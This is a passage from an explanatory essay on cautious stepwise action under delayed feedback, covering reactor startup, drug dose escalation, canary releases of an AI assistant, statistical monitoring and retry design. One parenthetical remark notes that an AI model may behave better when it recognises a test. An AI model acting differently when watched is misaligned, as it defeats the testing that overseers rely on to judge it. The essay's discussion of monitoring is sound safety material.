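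In the beer game, each case ordered eventually arrives as one case. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleague Ulrike Reichert devised a harder task, in which people have to discover what their actions do. The thermostat in a supermarket's cold store has broken, and the player has to bring the temperature to 4 °C with a single manual control. The temperature responds late, and nobody tells the player how strongly it responds. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, compare the problem to controlling blood sugar with insulin.

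Only about 20 percent of people coped adequately in the original study, and Güss and Dörner (2011) found the same in five countries in *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*. The typical error was to intervene too often. In *Fire and Ice* (Güss and Tuason, 2009), 535 students from those countries changed the setting about 77 times on average in a 12-minute session, or about once every nine seconds. Students who made more changes ended up further from the target overall. This is what we would expect if they were reacting to readings that did not yet reflect their last change. It doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the error, since someone whose cold store is too warm also has more reason to adjust the control.

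Small steps were not enough without pauses between them. *Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) gave the task to airline pilots. Almost 30 percent watched how the temperature developed, waited, and then made gradual corrections that brought it to the target. About 35 percent used what the study calls a cautious strategy, making small adjustments almost continuously. They were less successful, apparently because they never left the control alone long enough to notice the delay.

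### When the right response is to do nothing

Even after a pause long enough for effects to appear, an operator can make a bad decision by reacting to every difference from the target. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark. The marbles scatter around the mark even when the funnel is aimed perfectly. The Deming Institute explains that he used "tampering" to mean making a process worse by adjusting it without studying why its results vary.

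Suppose someone moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss. If a marble lands 3 centimetres to the right, they move the funnel 3 centimetres to the left. But the miss was random, so the funnel is now off target by 3 centimetres and the next marble adds a random miss of its own. Call the random part of each drop e. With this rule, each result is

new result = e(new) − e(last).

The two random parts are independent, so their variances add. If each has variance σ², the results have variance 2σ², twice what it would be if nobody had moved the funnel, and the typical miss is about 41 percent larger. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes another of Deming's rules, which is to put the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest. The marbles then wander further and further from the mark, because each new error adds to all the earlier ones.

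Suppose the parcel company's assistant gets about 40 complaints a day, and the count normally varies between 30 and 50. A manager who loosens the refund rules after a day with 48 complaints and tightens them after a day with 33 is reacting to normal variation. University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* lists reacting to a single customer's complaint among its everyday examples of this mistake. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* recommends that operators record normal variation on a control chart and adjust the process only when a result falls outside it. Many pauses should therefore end with no adjustment.

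Deming's result depends on each miss being unrelated to the next. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that this is rare in industries such as chemical production, where operators have adjusted processes continuously for decades with excellent results. If a batch of raw material is too wet, for example, the next reading will probably be off in the same direction, so a correction helps. In the simplest case, full correction reduces the variance when the correlation between one disturbance and the next is above one half, and increases it when the correlation is lower.

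An operator who can't tell whether her misses are random or come from a lasting error can correct part of each miss. If she corrects a share g of each miss and the misses are purely random, their variance is 2σ²/(2 − g). At g = 0.2 that is only 11 percent more than if she did nothing, and she will still gradually correct a lasting error. This is a reason for partial correction even when the operator knows exactly what her adjustment does, whereas Brainard's formula calls for a smaller action because its effect is uncertain.

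### Smaller steps near a limit

The operator in the first example could take equal steps because each unit had the same effect. In a nuclear reactor, the same amount of fuel has a much larger effect when the reactor is close to starting. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. When k is below 1, every chain dies out, and when k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. A working reactor is normally critical, and the danger is going well past that point unexpectedly.

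Engineers therefore watch the neutron count while the reactor is still below critical, with a steady source of neutrons nearby. Each neutron from the source leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). This multiplication grows without limit as k approaches 1, so its inverse falls to zero. The inverse is easier to use on a graph because engineers can extend a line through their measurements to see where it will reach zero.

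Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons a second before anyone adds fuel, 125 after 10 units and 200 after 25. The engineers divide the first count by each count to get the inverse multiplication, which is 1, 0.8 and 0.5. It falls by 0.02 for each unit of fuel, so it should reach zero at 50 units. Under one common rule, they can then add at most half of the remaining 25 units, or 12.5, before they measure again and update the prediction. In a laboratory exercise from Budapest's technical university (BME, 2020), students add only a small fraction of the predicted amount each time.

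If the engineers kept adding 10 units instead, the count would rise from 200 to about 333 at 35 units and 1,000 at 45, and the next 10 units would take the reactor past critical. With the half-distance rule, each full step roughly doubles the count. *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which halving the distance to criticality raises the count from 42 to 83 a second.

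Real measurements don't always fall on a straight line. Another page of that handbook, DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), gives the counts as an operator pulls a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, out of a reactor. The count is 50 a second with the rod fully in and 55 after 2 inches. From a line through those two points, the operator would expect the reactor to become critical at 22 inches. The count after 4 inches is 67, and a line through the last two points gives about 13 inches, which agrees with the rest of the data. An operator who trusted the first line and pulled the rod out 20 inches would have gone far past critical. Under the half-distance rule, she could have gone only to 12 inches, slightly below critical.

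The line can bend because the first inches of a rod's travel usually have little effect. The end of the rod sits at the edge of the reactor, where there are fewer neutrons to absorb. A detector close to the neutron source can cause a similar error, because it mostly counts neutrons straight from the source and barely registers the growing chain reaction. Both effects make criticality look further away in early readings than it is. The half-distance rule leaves a margin for this error, but the margin may not be large enough.

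The pause also has to get longer. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, the count typically settles within one or two minutes of a change, but takes longer the closer the reactor is to critical. Near critical, the chains last for more generations, so the total takes longer to build up. In the fuel example, the count at 37.5 units should settle at 400. If an engineer reads it too early and gets 320, the line will put criticality at about 58 units instead of 50. Moving half of the apparent remaining distance would then take her to about 48 units, much closer to the limit than she thinks.

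### Predicting the reading before taking the step

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first artificial nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium with cadmium rods to absorb neutrons. The team had measured the neutrons as the stack grew, so Fermi had a good estimate of how many layers it needed. Workers finished the 57th and last layer the night before the reactor started.

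Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell described the day in a 1946 official account. With the other rods out, the physicist George Weil pulled the last one out by hand, a short distance at a time. Before each pull, Fermi worked out on a slide rule how far the neutron count would rise and where it would level off. Everyone then waited for the count to level off, and Fermi compared it with his prediction. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod crashed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

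In the afternoon they resumed in the same way. At 3:25 Fermi asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the count would climb without levelling off. It did, and after 28 minutes he had the pile shut down. Its power had reached about half a watt.

Fermi learned more from each pause because he had predicted the reading first. A wrong prediction would have exposed a mistake in his theory while the pile was still safely below critical, and the correct ones gave him a reason to trust his estimate for the next pull. If he had only checked that nothing alarming had happened, every pull before the last would have passed, whether or not he understood the pile. American criticality-safety courses still use predictions this way. In a training experiment described by the US Nuclear Criticality Safety Program (NCSP, 2021), students stack thin sheets of enriched uranium between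 plastic plates, and they have to predict the result before an addition that they expect to take the stack past critical.

Fermi also had advantages that are rare in other fields. His theory was good, his readings settled within minutes, and his team could drop the rods back in almost at once. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor also appears seconds after the atoms split, so the reaction in a slightly supercritical pile grows slowly enough for people to control. Drug researchers also raise the dose step by step towards a limit they can't see, but their theory is much weaker, and many drugs can't be removed once a volunteer has taken them.

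### Raising the dose of a new drug

Researchers choose the first human dose mainly from animal tests. The traditional method is to find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, convert it to an equivalent dose for people by body surface area, and divide by a safety factor, usually at least 10. This works poorly if the drug affects people differently from animals. Researchers can also use experiments on human cells to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and start there. They then raise the dose cohort by cohort, giving it to sentinel volunteers first.

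As the dose rises, each increase is often a smaller percentage of the current dose. In one traditional scheme for cancer drugs, researchers double the first dose, then raise it by about 67, 50, 40 and 33 percent in successive steps. The reasoning resembles the half-distance rule, except that researchers don't know where the limit is. The next section discusses how much a handful of unharmed volunteers can prove about a dose.

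A 2006 trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London failed at the first dose. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody from the German company TeGenero that activated immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times the 0.1 given to the volunteers. On 13 March, staff infused eight healthy men about ten minutes apart, six with the drug and two with a placebo. The first symptoms appeared after about an hour. All six men given the drug developed a severe immune reaction and multiple organ failure. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

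If an effect takes 60 minutes to appear and each pause lasts 10 minutes, the formula from the gauge example gives five extra steps. Staff had started almost all the infusions by the time the first man fell ill. If they had waited two hours after giving the first man the drug, he would probably have been the only one harmed.

Britain's medicines regulator found no fault in the drug's manufacture or in the dose that staff gave, and concluded that the cause was an unpredicted biological action. A group of experts appointed by the government after the trial, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, was more critical of the design. Calculations for its inquiry suggested that the starting dose was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the drug's targets on human immune cells. The dose was close to having its maximum effect in people, although it was low compared with what monkeys had tolerated. The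 group recommended that researchers use all the available evidence to set the first dose, and observe each volunteer for an appropriate period before dosing the next. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on the subject in 2007.

The later failure, in the French city of Rennes, came after many successful stages. The research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system, for the Portuguese firm Bial. Eighty-four volunteers had taken it without serious harm. In the part of the trial with repeated daily doses, cohorts had received 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 milligrams. The next increase, to 50 milligrams, was the last and proportionally the largest in this part of the trial.

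Six volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning and stopped the trial later that day. The first man died on 17 January, and four of the others had neurological symptoms, some of them severe.

France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, found three major failings by Biotrial. The company did not find out enough about the man's condition before giving the other volunteers another dose, did not tell them about it, so they couldn't consider it when deciding whether to continue, and was late to inform the authorities. A scientific committee appointed by the French medicines agency criticised the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams and noted that much lower doses already blocked the target enzyme almost completely. It thought the drug had probably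 acted on something else in the brain and that repeated doses might have built up. After five days, each volunteer had taken 250 milligrams, more than the 200 that members of the previous cohort took in ten days, which is consistent with a gradual build-up but doesn't prove it.

We also can't know whether the sixth dose changed the outcome for the other five, since each had already taken five doses when the first man fell ill. But postponing it would have done little harm. None of them was sick, so none needed the drug, and a few hours' delay would have given Biotrial time to call the hospital.

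The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, and the revision took effect in February 2018. Besides the stopping rules described earlier, it covers trials that combine single and repeated doses, as the one in Rennes did. Researchers should set a maximum dose in advance and justify any dose above the one at which the drug has its full effect on the target. Before each increase, they should review drug levels in the blood and biological effects as well as side effects. The time between dosing one volunteer and the next, and between cohorts, should depend on how the drug behaves, including how long its effects take to appear.

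## How much does a passed check prove?

A passed check is evidence only against harms that would probably have shown up in it. In the Rennes trial, only a few of the 84 unharmed volunteers had taken any one dose. If six people take a dose and stay healthy, that proves very little about the dose, because one that seriously harms 39 percent of people would still leave all six unharmed one time in 20.

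### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a change does harm in a share p of trials, and no trial affects another. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5 percent when np is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than

p = 3/n,

a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. They give the rule for more than 30 cases. For six volunteers it gives 50 percent instead of 39.

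Suppose the parcel company's new model handles 10,000 conversations on Monday without serious harm. The rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 conversations a day at full release. If the model handles another 20,000 conversations on Tuesday and Wednesday without serious harm, that upper limit falls to 100 a day.

A harm that happens once in 100,000 conversations would happen about ten times a day at full release. The canary, which gets 1 percent of traffic, has only a 10 percent chance of showing it even once on Monday, and a 26 percent chance by Thursday. A 95 percent chance requires about 300,000 conversations, which would take 30 days in the canary or about seven hours at full release.

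The limit of 300 a day is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The true rate is probably lower, especially if the model did well in testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, recommends combining the count with what people already know. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding cautious limits together gives too high a limit for the total. If the company sets a limit of 300 a day for each of ten kinds of harm, the limits add up to 3,000, although 10,000 conversations with no harm of any kind put the limit for all ten together at 300.

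A forecasting method may help testers learn more from a small test of a language model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. They then measure how the highest of these chances rises as they add questions, and extend the trend to larger numbers of questions. They were able to predict when several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, would emerge across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The company could use this method before Monday, but the forecast would be unreliable if its customers asked very different questions from those in the test.

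### Looking more than once

The company planned to look at the results on Thursday, but its engineers can see the figures all week. Suppose they compare the canary's failure rate with the control's, using a test that, run once, gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the two models are equally good. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the chance of a false alarm when people repeat such a test as data accumulate and stop at the first alarm. It is about 8 percent with two looks, 14 percent with five and 25 percent with 20. Five separate tests on fresh data would give 23 percent. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

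Repeated attempts can also produce false passes. If a check catches 60 percent of bad changes and a team reruns it until the change passes, a bad change has a 78 percent chance of getting through within three tries.

The simplest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each one. Stuart Pocock (1977) proposed using the same limit every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979) proposed a limit that is very strict at first and relaxes later. The table shows the chance of a false alarm that each method allows at each of five evenly spaced looks, considered on its own. Both methods keep the total chance of a false alarm across the five looks at 5 percent.

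| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's limits are better at stopping a very bad change early, which matters most when customers are already using it. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the last look is almost as sensitive as a single test, so they suit a clinical trial that needs a firm answer at the end. A later method by Gordon Lan and David DeMets lets people change the number and timing of the looks, provided they track how much of the 5 percent they have used. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports that the music streaming company uses this method. It also notes that the suitability of a method depends on whether data arrive in daily batches or continuously.

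### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every result. Suppose the company tries the new model on refund requests, where a failure rate of 1 percent would be acceptable and 3 percent would not. The company wants at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a model that fails 1 percent of the time, and at most a 10 percent chance of accepting one that fails 3 percent of the time.

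The company starts with a score of 1. After each run, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 3 percent failure rate divided by its probability at a 1 percent rate. A failure triples the score, and a clean run multiplies it by 97/99, lowering it by about 2 percent. The company stops the change if the score reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, and clears it if the score falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

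If nothing fails, the score reaches the lower limit after 111 runs. With one failure, it takes 166 runs. Two failures can't stop the change because they multiply the score by at most 9. Three failures can stop it if they all happen within the first 22 runs. If the third failure happens at run 40, the score is only about 13, so the test continues.

The test takes about 200 runs on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs nearly 400. It is shorter because it can stop early when a model is very good or very bad. However, it only distinguishes between two failure rates that the company chose in advance. A model that fails 2 percent of the time could pass or fail the test, and by the rule of three, 111 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.7 percent.

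### Checking as often as you like

Wald's score can also serve as a gambler's money. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the model fails more than 1 percent of the time. Each failure triples his money and each clean run takes about 2 percent of it. If the model fails exactly 1 percent of the time, each bet multiplies his money on average by

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1,

so the game is fair. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the gambler could stop as soon as he had 20 dollars and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. For any false-alarm rate α, Ville's inequality is

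P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The engineers can therefore check after every conversation for as long as they like, sound the alarm at 20, and still have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call a measure of evidence like the gambler's money an e-value, and they call methods that work this way anytime-valid. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the results of these methods hold even if people stop for a reason unrelated to the data. However, the alarm is slower. Three failures now trigger it only if they come within the first 17 runs, rather than the first 22.

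Netflix uses methods of this kind to test new versions of its app. Its developers had been repeating tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch faults early, according to Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. To show the effect, the researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while the anytime-valid test gave none. Its 5 percent limit on false alarms covers an unlimited number of looks, so it should rarely give any in so short a run.

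Lindon and colleagues describe two real canaries at Netflix, tested with a false-alarm limit of 1 percent. In one, the new version took longer to start playing a film, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test caught it in 11 seconds. They estimate that the old tests would have taken at least 30 minutes. The new test compares all the waiting times instead of the averages, because a version can have the same average wait but leave viewers with slow connections waiting much longer. It can also pass a version once there is enough data to show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. The two examples show how quickly a large service can find a serious fault, but not how many faults the test misses, because Netflix selected both and both were successes.

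### Monitoring a model after its release

An AI model can pass its canary and get worse later because its surroundings change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several causes, including new kinds of users, changes to the documents a model uses, and people trying to misuse it, and recommends that developers monitor models continuously after release. Such changes also make canary results harder to interpret. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canaries for models in changing conditions have received little formal study, and that the recent data used to retrain a model may be corrupted by the problem the retraining was meant to solve.

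Monitoring has no planned end, so even a very good alarm will eventually go off by mistake. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) studies AI systems that revise themselves in rounds, and it limits how often false alarms happen instead of trying to prevent them altogether. With a setting of 0.01, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 rounds, assuming the test results within each round are independent.

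The alarm should also respond only to the kind of change it is meant to detect. In a recession, more borrowers fail to repay their loans, even if a bank's model still ranks them correctly by risk. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor that takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks whether they came from the loans the model rated as risky. It can run indefinitely without raising the false-alarm rate. But lenders find out about defaults only months later, and no statistical method removes that delay. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites some methods that allow for late results and others that estimate errors before the results arrive. Methods of the second kind work only as well as their estimates.

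A check also applies only to the version that went through it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 language models that ten companies offered over the internet. In just over four months, the tests found signs of 37 changes, in 29 of the models. Two of the companies declined to give details when asked, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. If the parcel company rents its model from such a supplier, the model its customers later use may not be the one it tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an AI system be unable to change itself during its canary, and that a specific person or body have the authority to stop it.

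### What the statistics leave out

All of these methods assume that the trials in the canary resemble the ones that come later. If the company gives the new model only to customers who volunteer to try it, it may learn little about customers who are confused or angry. New Relic's *canary deploys best practices*, advice from a company that sells monitoring software, gives the example of a database in which one or two parts mostly store new data and the rest mostly look up old data. A canary placed only on the parts that look up data would miss a fault in the parts that store it. The control can also differ from the canary, for instance because its servers have been running for weeks and have full caches. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool, therefore recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary and comparing the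 two.

In the rule of three, n includes only trials whose effects have had time to appear. Wrong advice about a warranty may not come to light for months, so n for that error can stay at zero until then, however many conversations the model has handled.

Some harms appear only at scale. Suppose the old model passes 5 percent of conversations to human staff and the new one passes 10 percent. During a canary release, when the new model handles 1 percent of conversations, staff get 500 extra cases on top of about 50,000 a day and hardly notice. At full release their work doubles, and the queue may never clear. The engineers could have predicted this from the canary only by comparing how often the two models pass conversations to staff, because the waiting time for staff would have looked normal.

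The count also includes only the harms that somebody detects. If reviewers spot half of the harmful conversations, a clean result in 10,000 allows up to 600 a day instead of 300. If nobody checks whether the assistant's legal advice is correct, the result sets no limit on bad legal advice at all. (An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which a later section covers.)

Failures often come in clusters. Suppose the new model goes badly wrong whenever a courier firm's tracking service is down, about one day in 50. A three-day canary has only a 6 percent chance of including such a day. For this kind of failure, n is 3, the number of days, even though the company has 30,000 conversations. Three clean days rule out only problems that occur on more than 63 percent of days. Repeated measurements of the same customer create a similar problem, because someone with an unusual account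 may have the same trouble every time. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) warns that repeated looks at such data are harder to handle correctly, even for companies that already use sequential tests.

### Time, size and choice of metrics

According to New Relic, the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič described a trade-off he called the triangle of canarying in his 2018 talk *Canarying Well*. A longer canary gives better data but delays the release. A larger one represents the whole service better but does more damage if the change is bad. More metrics can reveal more kinds of fault but produce more false signals.

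A canary's size and duration can partly replace each other. If the old model fails in 1 percent of conversations and the new one in 2 percent, the company needs about 1,000 conversations for an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, which takes about two and a half hours with a 1 percent canary. If the new model fails in 1.1 percent, the company needs about 80,000 conversations, which takes eight days. A 10 percent canary would reach that number in less than a day, but it would allow less time for slow effects to appear, and if something went badly wrong, ten times as many customers would be affected before anyone could react.

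If the company checks 12 unrelated metrics and allows each a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 46 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm. The company can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm on each metric, but then it catches fewer real faults. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, chosen for how clearly they reflect problems that users would notice. If a canary keeps giving false alarms, its operators may start to ignore it or turn it off.

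The company can choose a different point in the triangle for each stage. Google's engineers suggest a small first stage that looks only for obvious trouble, such as crashes, followed by larger stages with subtler metrics. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* takes the same approach, with a first stage that lasts from a few hours to a day and can detect a fivefold rise in crashes, but is too small for finer comparisons. New Relic recommends that a canary handle 5 to 10 percent of a service's work and run for at least an hour, or 4 to 24 hours for critical services. These figures come from one company's experience. They would be reckless where a single failure could kill someone, and the times would be far too short where the harm takes a month to appear.

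### A run of successes

Even if each change is fairly safe, the risk adds up over many changes. If each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A firm that makes a change every working day makes 100 in 20 weeks. It has about an even chance of making 68 changes in a row without a serious failure, and by then its staff may well believe their process is safe.

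To keep the chance of any failure in 100 changes to 5 percent, the firm has to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.05 percent. To demonstrate that from its record alone, it would need almost 6,000 changes without a failure. The early changes would also be weak evidence about the later ones, since the software, staff and customers would have changed. Firms that need such low risks have to rely mainly on understanding each change and limiting the damage it can do.

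The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Shuttles had flown 24 earlier missions without the loss of a vehicle, but that record rules out only a loss rate above about 12 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA staff's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

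The shuttle's flight record did contain a warning, if damage was counted as well as losses. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but it had eroded some as early as the second flight, in 1981. The worst erosion that Feynman discusses was a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. NASA's managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to prevent any damage under the expected load. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through when a lorry crosses, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it didn't collapse. The O-rings' design did not allow for erosion, so any erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint and could not predict how bad the next case would be. The shuttle had therefore failed its check in 1981 by Fermi's standard, which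 compares each result with a prediction.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was unusually cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest launch temperature so far. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The link to cold became clear when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches below 65 °F (18 °C) had damaged rings, compared with only three of the warmer ones.

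In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of work on NASA's documents and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. She disputed the conclusion, which many people had reached, that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. When a ring came back with unexpected damage, engineers and managers analysed it, found reasons to consider it acceptable, and treated that amount of damage as normal from then on. They did the same when the next ring was slightly worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision departed only slightly from the last, so none looked reckless to the people making it.

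Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. NASA was Thiokol's customer and wanted to launch, and the engineers who objected had no authority to stop it. The commission had also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Nor had everyone come to see the damage as normal, since Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew. Vaughan's account explains the years of flights with damaged rings better than it explains the night before the launch, when several engineers clearly opposed launching. Normalised deviance is also easier to find after a disaster, because organisations that accept small departures and never have an accident rarely get an inquiry.

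A company can drift in the same way if it compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose every version of the assistant fails 10 percent more often than the one before. A three-day canary can't reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so each version may well pass. After ten versions, the assistant fails 2.6 times as often as it did at the start. To notice this, the company has to compare each version with a fixed limit set before the first release, and stop when a version exceeds that limit, even if the version is hardly worse than the last.

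## What should happen when an attempt fails or its result is unknown?

Whether to retry after a failure depends on why the attempt failed. If an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time and failures are random and independent, allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to 96 percent. But if the failures occur because 20 percent of cases are impossible, the rate stays at 80 percent however many times the attempt is repeated.

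Failures are often a mixture of the two. Suppose 10 percent of cases are impossible, and an attempt at any other case succeeds eight times in nine. The first attempt still succeeds 80 percent of the time. But half of the failures are impossible cases, so a second attempt has a 44 percent chance of success, and a third only 9 percent. If success is worth 100 and each attempt costs 20, the second attempt is worth making but the third isn't.

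To make a retry more likely to succeed, someone first has to find out what state the system is in and change something. They might use a different tool, call in a more experienced colleague or repair a part. Waiting is enough if the cause will pass by itself, as a brief network fault usually does.

### Did the first attempt take effect?

Suppose the parcel company's assistant tells a payment firm to refund a customer $40, and no answer comes back within ten seconds. The request may have got lost, the firm may still be working on it, or the firm may have paid and its confirmation got lost. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an Amazon Builders' Library article for software engineers, warns that a request may have taken effect even if it timed out (the sender gave up after a set wait). If the company pays 5,000 refunds a day, loses one confirmation in a thousand and sends those requests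 again, each day it will pay about five customers twice.

The company could ask the payment firm whether the refund exists. This usually works, but large systems take time to copy new records to all their machines, so the firm may briefly report an existing refund as "not found". It is safer to make the refund idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. The company attaches a unique number to each refund, and the payment firm keeps a list of the numbers it has handled. If the same number arrives again, the firm returns the first result without paying again.

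Some operations are idempotent without such a number. Setting a customer's address to 12 Mill Lane twice has the same result as setting it once. But if the customer changes it to 9 Park Road between the two attempts, the second restores the old address. So an operation that is safe to repeat immediately may not be safe to repeat an hour later.

If the timeout is too short, the company retries requests that were about to succeed. Amazon's engineers choose how many false timeouts they will accept, such as one in a thousand, and set the timeout to the time within which 99.9 percent of requests finish. In one Amazon system with a limit of about 20 milliseconds, a few requests timed out after each release, even though the new code was fine. Newly started servers first had to set up a secure connection, which took longer than the limit.

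### How long to wait, and when to give up

A client (a program that sends requests to another) should first check what kind of failure occurred. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a handbook chapter on outages that spread, says not to retry permanent errors or malformed requests, because they will never succeed. If the parcel company asks for a refund to an account that doesn't exist, it has to correct the account number before trying again.

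When a failure may be temporary, engineers retry with exponential backoff, in which each wait is longer than the last, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to a maximum. If a thousand clients fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule, they will all retry together and may overload the server again. Engineers therefore add a random delay, called jitter, to spread out the retries.

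Backoff doesn't limit the total number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 new requests arrive every second, each client tries up to four times, and every attempt fails for an hour. The server will soon receive about 4,000 requests a second, even if clients wait a minute between tries, because retries of earlier requests arrive alongside new ones.

A retry budget sets that limit. In Google's example, a program may make 60 retries a minute and reports a failure to its user once it has used them up. Conference slides from USENIX (2018), a computing association, suggest limiting retries to 10 percent of outgoing requests. With that limit, the server in the earlier example would get about 1,110 requests a second instead of 4,000. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, Amazon's tools for outside programmers combine backoff, jitter and a retry quota by default.

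A circuit breaker goes further by stopping all calls to a service once errors pass a set level. It usually lets a few through later to check whether the service has recovered. Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers give a system a second way of behaving, which is hard to test, and can make recovery much slower. Amazon prefers to let clients retry freely until they use up a saved allowance of retries, and then only at a fixed, slow rate.

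### How one request becomes 64

Retries multiply when several layers of a system each make their own, and they can add load to a part that is already overloaded. Suppose a customer's app calls a web server, which calls an internal service, which calls a database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three layers above it tries four times, one tap in the app can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database requests. Five layers with three tries each can produce 243.

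Amazon usually retries at only one point in the chain, so retries can't multiply across layers. If that point is at the top, each retry repeats all the work below it, including the parts that succeeded. The parcel company could easily overlook some of the layers where retries happen. Its payment software might retry three times, the assistant might call that software again when it reports an error, and the customer might then type "try again".

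Retries at even one layer can overload a server. In an example from Google, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, and then 300. If new requests later fall to 9,000 a second, the server may still not recover, because it can be using much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway.

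### When the overload outlives its cause

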